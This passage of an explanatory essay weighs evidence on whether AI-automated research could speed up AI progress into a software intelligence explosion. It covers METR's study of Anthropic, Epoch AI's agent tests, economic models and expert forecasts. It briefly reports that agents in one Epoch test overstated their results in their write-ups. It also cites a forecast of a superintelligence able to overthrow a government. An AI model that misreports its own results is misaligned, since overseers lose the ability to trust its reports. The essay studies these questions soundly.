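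Even the size of the improvement is uncertain, because nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go. Assuming the reducible loss shrinks with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers (α = 0.093), the fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would be equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute if the code were perfectly predictable, and about 110 times as much if no model could get below 0.5. The true exponent for large models on this code may well be different, which widens the range further.

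The measurements themselves are also in doubt. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900, a model that predicts the file equally well overall will have an 11% higher loss per token with the second. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began two years later.

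The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The choice to test on code also matters, because a model trained on more code will predict code better even if it hasn't improved at anything else.

Microsoft's result makes a pure artefact less likely, since a model from another company also scored far below GPT-4. It doesn't show that a second laboratory found the same ideas independently, because Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI. The loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, according to a curve Kaplan published. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

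### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal records between August and October 2026. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures for compute and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its report on 5 November, and thezvi quotes its main findings.

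Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's capability index as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change.

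According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The public can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That reason would make sense whether the speedup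 came from a few transferable methods or a long list of small ones.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it included fewer internal models. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate before or after. Infobae also cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

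Reports from staff are more dramatic but less informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

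The volume of code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies a researcher's total output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a textbook model, the gain depends on how important coding is to research. If research output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), eight times as much code doubles output when s is one third, but raises it by only about 23% when s is one tenth.

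OpenAI's and METR's accounts could both be correct, although OpenAI's footnote seems to contradict METR by giving automation only a smaller part in the acceleration of 2026. The accounts are about different companies, and OpenAI was explaining its pretraining loss, while METR was explaining test scores after all stages of training. They also cover different times. METR's 80% is for October 2026, after AI's contribution had been growing for months, and OpenAI says that its most recent models already contain meaningful design contributions from AI.

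McCandlish says that METR found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly helps researchers and seldom works autonomously. If so, the company doubled its pace mostly by carrying out and testing ideas faster, while people still supplied the important ones. The labour of trying ideas seems to have limited Anthropic at least as much as a shortage of them, although one speedrun contestant called ideas the bottleneck.

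### Tests of whether AI can invent training methods

AI is already very good at making existing methods run faster. Anthropic gives each new model the same piece of training code to speed up. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task is optimization, because the training method stays the same and the only aim is speed.

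Such gains can have little effect on a whole training run. METR cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. About 18 improvements of that size would equal one of Amodei's small multipliers.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents can invent a training method. They chose a human invention that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked the agents to find a new method that would improve performance by as much, and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their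 write-ups.

Two newer models that already had information about the human method did better but didn't fully match its performance, so the idea alone wasn't enough. The details also have to be right, as the speedrun and the retests of optimizers have shown for human researchers.

The test may be harder than it looks because Owen and Bye picked a method that had worked from among all those tried around that time. A typical research team with the same budget might not have matched it either. Anthropic's restrictions may also have lowered Fable 5's result. METR quotes the company's documentation as saying that it limits the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models. Anthropic's examples concern large-scale pretraining and chip design, so the limits may not have affected this experiment, but they make public tests of Claude's research ability harder to trust.

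Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in what they call a shadow evaluation, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, had an agent take six days to write its own paper on each, and asked the original authors to review the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, with an extra run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for graphics processors.

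The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They also proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automatic reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else, though each had more than half its budget left.

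This failure matters for the supply of key ideas because an agent that discards its own good idea after one bad test is no more useful than one that never has the idea. Much of the history of neural networks consists of people persisting with methods that had performed badly. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

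Both tests used models that the companies have since surpassed, so the results are better evidence of what agents lacked in the summer of 2026 than of what they will lack in 2027.

### Discovery rates in public records

If AI were already producing many more discoveries, public records should eventually show it. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an acceleration in three areas. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that errors probably remain.

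The clearest change was in software security. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 from January to early August 2026. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39. In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found that AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture. They considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

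They found no clear acceleration in optimization, the area most like the search for training methods. They examined seven records of progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for image networks, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial program for planning problems. Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate, and only one change to its code was credited to a language model, a 0.6% speedup. An AI system had set the latest accepted record in the image contest by cutting training time 23%, but human contestants had made gains as large before.

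Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle because researchers had reported that even simple AI systems could beat the best known solutions to several optimization problems. They suggest that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of Mythos Preview use for that work, and few people would spend a similar amount on a chess program. AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, which would be consistent with METR's later findings at Anthropic.

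Their survey also predates the two speedrun records of October 2026, which cut the training time tenfold. Those records show how quickly a flat trend can become out of date, but they don't show that AI can supply large ideas, because a person, Brunborg, submitted them.

### The analogy with mathematics

Pachocki forecasts a rapid series of advances in pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027, based on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to appear one after another. He argues that an equally sudden change is plausible in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple insights.

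Mathematics does show that slow progress is a poor guide to what comes next. In August, METR found only weak evidence that progress there was accelerating. By November, OpenAI was reporting that one of its models had answered a series of questions that former mathematicians on its staff had long thought about. Researchers surveying training methods in the summer of 2027 could likewise find nothing a few months before a breakthrough. But thezvi notes that many things about the models were improving at once, so the timing doesn't prove that the lower loss produced the mathematical ability. If better reasoning training was responsible, a further fall in loss might not bring a similar jump in another field.

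The history of deep learning partly supports the claim about missed insights. Residual connections, for example, only add a single term to a formula. Many researchers compared new optimizers with AdamW at a badly chosen learning rate, and an AI system that tested every default setting could have found a better rate in an afternoon. Other ideas came late for reasons that more intelligence wouldn't have removed. Backpropagation needed faster computers, and reasoning training needed pretrained models that could already solve some problems.

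The two fields differ most in how researchers find out whether an idea is right. A computer can easily check a formal proof line by line, and a correct proof stays correct. Researchers have to try a training method to see if it works, and the result varies by chance, depends on the rest of the training setup and may change at a larger scale.

Some of these experiments now take only a tiny share of a large laboratory's compute. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s could, in principle, repeat all the computation behind the original Transformer paper 200,000 times a day. It could do nearly 90 training runs a day at 10²³ FLOP each, the scale at which the Chinchilla correction gives a sevenfold gain. At 10²⁶ FLOP each, it could do only about 30 runs a year, even if it used the chips for nothing else.

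Chance results would be manageable because repeating the tests would remove most of them. Suppose AI agents proposed 10,000 methods, of which 10 worked, and tested each in an experiment that passes 80% of the methods that work and 1% of those that don't. About 8 good methods and 100 bad ones would pass. Repeating the test on those 108 would leave about 6 good methods and 1 bad one, for about 1% more compute. People who test one favourite idea at a time can't filter so many candidates.

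Repeating small tests more times wouldn't help with ideas whose value appears only at scale, such as the Chinchilla correction, because the tests would reject them every time. Small tests would also pass methods like HybridNorm that break down in larger models. Agents could reduce this problem by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing the slopes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM and the Transformer. But extrapolating over several orders of magnitude turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the prediction, so the laboratory would still need some large runs to check which slopes hold.

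Easy checking can't fully explain the success in mathematics, though. Anyone can score a chess program or a speedrun entry automatically, yet METR saw no acceleration in those areas by August. The agents in the speedrun mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, even when experiments took only a few minutes. Either they weren't yet good enough at inventing methods, or those narrow contests had few simple insights left to find.

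If AI produced a rapid series of new ideas, the first would therefore probably be methods that already help in small models, including old ones that people abandoned too early. Ideas like the Transformer, whose full value appears only at large scale, would take longer to confirm because laboratories can run large experiments least often. Faster research could still produce such ideas sooner than people would alone. How much sooner depends on whether better methods improve the AI systems doing the research, and on how much computing power companies will divert from their products to test the ideas.

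## What the evidence implies for the speed of capability growth

Pachocki expects many new ideas in quick succession. Other forecasters expect a slowdown or a single sudden jump, based on the same history. They disagree mostly about how long computing power can keep growing, whether AI can replace human researchers, and whether current methods lack something important.

### Growth that follows compute

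If most progress comes from scaling up a few old ideas, it should slow when growth in compute slows. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that when training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would rise by about 27%. If compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop growing too, regardless of how many researchers the laboratories employed.

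Compute has grown quickly for a reason that may not last. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has risen 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, and could switch production to AI chips. Chipmakers can convert that capacity only once, and after that they have to build new factories.

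Recent evidence contradicts the simplest version of this argument. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. But laboratories also use compute to do research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. A laboratory can speed up this way without larger training runs, but it still needs more chips. Even though progress doesn't closely follow the size of training runs, it could therefore slow if the supply of chips grows more slowly.

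### The condition for a feedback loop

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do, and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input S rises in proportion to software efficiency A. Substituting this into the idea production function, growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β), gives

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

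If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises, because the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so growth speeds up when r > 1. Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

In this equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes four months.

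| β | r | Gain after one year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 12-fold | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8-fold | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 6-fold | 80 months |

In the first row, efficiency becomes infinite after about 31 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The gains after one year are close enough across the cases that, with measurements as noisy as today's, nobody could be sure which case applied, so a year of fast progress would not establish that an explosion had begun.

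In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also pointed out, as Epoch AI notes, that many estimates of r are already close to 1 and are probably too low, because those estimates assume that software improves only threefold a year.

Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A reader objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

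### Efficiency and capability

The assumption that S rises in proportion to A treats two kinds of efficiency as one. Most estimates of software progress measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run a model. The two can improve at different rates.

More copies also don't help with work that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. In this model, better technology produces more AI research per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If the second effect is weak, additional AI researchers soon have to wait for people.

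According to Anthropic figures cited by Patel, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90% it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter most, and these may well include judging which ideas deserve another try, which agents did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' tests.

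### Researchers and experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) study how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, researchers can run fewer experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. When σ is low, adding researchers helps little without more compute.

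| σ | Condition for an explosion with a fixed number of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

Here γ is the weight of compute in research. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the condition holds in the first row and fails in the other two. A negative β means ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

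A low σ limits the gain from adding researchers. Suppose σ is 0.5, and compute and labour have equal weight and start at equal amounts. Ten times as many researchers would then raise effective research by 82%, and an infinite number would only double it. AI could therefore make research about twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, and then run into a limit. METR's finding doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1.

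Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. These data give an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make an explosion possible.

The price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. Repeating the estimate with the number of these experiments in place of raw compute gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers does not help at all without more large experiments.

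The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of OpenAI's research spending, which put it at a third of training spending in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The second estimate therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could afford never changed. The problem with the first estimate is that companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better, and such purchases are little evidence of whether compute can replace researchers.

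Better predictions from small experiments would also ease the bottleneck. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can do a thousand of them with the compute of one large run. But this increases the number of useful experiments only once, which alone doesn't produce an explosion in the second version of the model. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from ever smaller ones. Human researchers still make such predictions unreliably, as the failure of HybridNorm in larger models illustrated.

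*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two possible shortages to those of human labour and experimental compute. A laboratory might have too few chips to run its AI researchers, or too few to train its next model. The shortage of training chips matters most if key ideas need scale to work.

### Why scale-dependent methods cut both ways

Based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, holding compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have removed about half (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if this were true in general, the estimate of r would halve, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

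This correction almost cancels the one for faster software progress. The value of r roughly doubles if software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, then halves if half of that improvement needs growing compute. After reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho thought an explosion less likely than before, but still gave about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency in a single year. Ho adds that the compute bottleneck may be weaker if progress comes mainly from better data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

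Even half of r could be too high, because most of the gain that remains at fixed compute came from the Transformer. Without another idea of that size, progress would be much slower. The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence against a lower estimate, because its contestants made large gains without extra processors. However, they borrowed many of their methods, sometimes from people with far more compute.

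Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms also give a reason to expect faster progress than the past suggests. Larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible that don't help, or even hurt, smaller ones. If an explosion began when companies could train models with 10³² FLOP, there might be many ideas to find that are useless at 10²⁷. In that case, the slow past progress at fixed compute would be a poor guide. Reasoning training is a possible precedent, since it barely works in models too weak to solve any of the problems.

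Scale also makes good ideas easier to notice. A method that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain with more compute, and nobody needs careful tuning to see a difference that large. Forethought gives the example of a world where the Transformer had not been invented by 2026. Someone who then built a very bad version might get a 100-fold gain over the LSTM instead of a 1,000-fold gain, and would still know at once that it was better.

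This affects proposals to slow AI by limiting the size of training runs. One proposal that Forethought discusses would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then after five years a run at the cap could match a run today with 243 times as much compute. If it halved every 13 months, which is Forethought's figure for progress when compute is held fixed, the factor would be about 25. Limits on compute would therefore stay effective for longer than people had assumed. Limits on research would work less well if training runs kept growing, because larger runs would make the forbidden ideas easier to find.

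### New ideas that AI has not read about

AI systems might be worse at using the ideas they invent than the ones people invented. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of papers, tutorials and pieces of code. For a new method, they would have only the few papers AI had written. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI could reach the level of human researchers with today's methods, replace those methods, and then fall below the human level again because it was worse at using the replacements.

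Laboratories could reduce the problem by having AI write thousands of examples of each new method in use, but that takes time and compute. A replacement for the Transformer would need many more examples than a small change to the optimizer, so the extra time and compute would probably be greatest for key ideas.

Data quality could become another obstacle. Developers have improved their data mostly by selecting good human writing, paying experts and building exercises from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks it can, partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving the problem. Forethought expects these obstacles to slow an explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. This is a judgement that nobody has yet tested on an AI system that had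 to master a method it had invented.

### Whether one missing idea could cause a jump

In 2008, before modern language models existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI capability would jump suddenly. Yudkowsky argued that a few insights into how minds work could let a small team build a system able to improve its own design, which might then overtake the rest of the world within weeks. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to science and spaceflight.

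Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements spread across many organizations. He argued that a capable mind needs a huge amount of knowledge as well as a good design, so a small team would have to trade with others for most of what it needed.

The history of deep learning supports parts of both arguments. Eight people developed the Transformer with little compute, as Yudkowsky might have predicted. But they published it, other companies adopted it within a year or two, and it became powerful only after developers trained it using enormous amounts of text and computing power, which is closer to Hanson's account.

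In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, argued against sudden jumps. He wrote that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky replied in a series of discussions in 2021 that economic statistics and smooth curves of test scores could miss the abilities that matter, and that regulation could hold back AI's effect on the economy until very late.

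Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction on which they differed, which was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only weakly, because he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did.

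Progress looks more gradual on broader measures, with a modest jump and a steeper slope when reasoning models arrived. The largest jump in the speedrun, Brunborg's sixfold gain, would equal about nine months of progress if frontier software improved tenfold a year. People can still have some warning when a field has jumps of that size.

Gradual progress can also be very fast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed AI development. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was mostly about whether weaker systems would come first, so a short forecast doesn't mean he has accepted the case for a jump.

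### Byrnes's argument for a new paradigm

Byrnes expects a sudden change for a different reason. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two views of what happens after someone finds a new approach in machine learning. On one view, which Byrnes loosely associates with Christiano, people quickly get close to the best results that the available data and hardware allow. On the other, they must spend thousands of person-years finding many improvements that together make the approach orders of magnitude more efficient.

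Byrnes favours the first view, and cites as weak support the estimate that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain. On this view, a new approach that could lead to human-level AI would be inefficient only briefly. Byrnes expects such an approach to replace language models and to learn without large collections of human text. An efficient version would need very little compute to train, so researchers could test changes much faster than they can now. Byrnes thus uses Christiano's premise about how quickly people improve a method to argue for the sudden change that Christiano argued against.

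The speedrun partly supports each view. Contestants found a 31-fold improvement on fixed hardware and text, far more than the first view suggests. But at METR's estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1%, the whole improvement would have taken less than three person-years, and the early records took much less time. The estimate excludes the work of inventing the methods that contestants borrowed, which may have been many times larger.

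The main weakness of Byrnes's case is that nobody has demonstrated an approach with these properties. Every key idea since AlexNet became powerful as data or compute grew, and most had weaker versions that worked first. Attention improved recurrent translation systems for three years before the Transformer removed the recurrence. Byrnes accepts that analogies with language models are not strong evidence either way.

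People also disagree about whether the Transformer was a jump. In the forum discussion *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture*, one participant argued that it was a break because language models had no smooth scaling laws before it. Another replied that Baidu's researchers had published power laws for LSTMs in 2017 without citing the Transformer paper. Both could be partly right, since LSTMs did improve predictably with scale, but more slowly than Transformers on Gundlach and colleagues' curves.

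If nobody had invented the Transformer until the 2020s, the break would have been larger, and could have been a real jump, because its first users would have had far more compute and gained far more from it at once. But Forethought's point about scale applies here too, since the Transformer's advantage would have grown with compute and made the idea harder to miss. Large jumps are therefore most likely to come from ideas that nobody can easily test on existing hardware, or that stay useless until several other advances have been made.

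### Who thinks new ideas are needed

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents were academics. The survey came only months after the first reasoning models, and it isn't clear whether they counted reasoning training as scaling or as the kind of new idea they thought AI still needed.

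Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research", now with much larger computers. He thought that current models generalize far worse than people and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Yann LeCun goes further and argues, as he has for years, that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

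Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that he still held his 2017 hypothesis that a few scaled-up inputs matter most. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that he gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expected this to happen first with a smaller model, because the best models are expensive and take many people to build.

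Amodei and Clark run a company that would benefit if they were right, while LeCun and Sutskever run companies that would benefit if new ideas were necessary. Changes of mind are more informative than any of these positions. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

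AI's success in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that machine learning needs them even less, because its researchers mostly want to know whether a training method works, while mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. He adds that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from what they already knew.

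If Douglas is right, searching for ideas faster could matter a great deal in a field that gets a major one about once every three years. But if the Transformer had arrived two years earlier, less compute would have been available, and on Gundlach and colleagues' curves its advantage would at first have been about 2.7 times smaller.

Another objection, raised by a critic in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure of progress that AI can optimize without gaming it. Patel suggests several, including the loss on unseen text, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Loss alone would be a bad choice, because an AI that searched only for lower pretraining loss would have discarded reasoning training.

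Ege Erdil, who helped write *Estimating Idea Production* and now works at Google DeepMind, remains more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone will set off runaway progress within three years, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such runaway progress above 50%. Both said that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that even the lower one justified serious preparation.

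Kokotajlo accepts that today's systems need far more data than people do, but expects such weaknesses to disappear quickly once AI has automated the research. So Sutskever could be right that the field needs new ideas, and progress could still be very fast if AI supplied them. *AI #194* warns that many people changed their forecasts too much after METR's report on Anthropic, and advises readers to prepare both for drastic change in 2027 and for a fairly normal 2029.

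### Findings that would favour each forecast

Forecasters can defend such different speeds partly because the models rest on so little data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that targeted experiments would do more to settle the matter than further modelling. A reader of that post would rather study the remaining obstacles directly, such as how much data AI needs to learn a new task and whether it can keep learning on the job. The table includes both kinds of evidence.

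| Finding | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|
| Software progress nearly stops when a laboratory holds its compute constant | Capabilities grow with compute and slow down when it does |
| Efficiency keeps doubling in less and less time with a fixed number of chips | A software intelligence explosion |
| Ten times as many AI researchers, with no more compute for experiments, barely speed up research | One limited increase in speed, followed by a compute bottleneck |
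| AI learns to predict the results of large training runs from ever smaller ones | A weaker compute bottleneck and faster progress |
| AI invents a major training method, and its successors master it without human writing about it | Fast progress even if current methods are not enough |
| AI keeps recombining known methods and drops its own best ideas too early | Progress limited by how fast people find key ideas |
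| A new approach needs little data or compute and overtakes the best models within months of first working | A sudden jump, as Byrnes expects |
| New approaches start out weaker than existing ones and improve over several years | Gradual change, which could still be fast |
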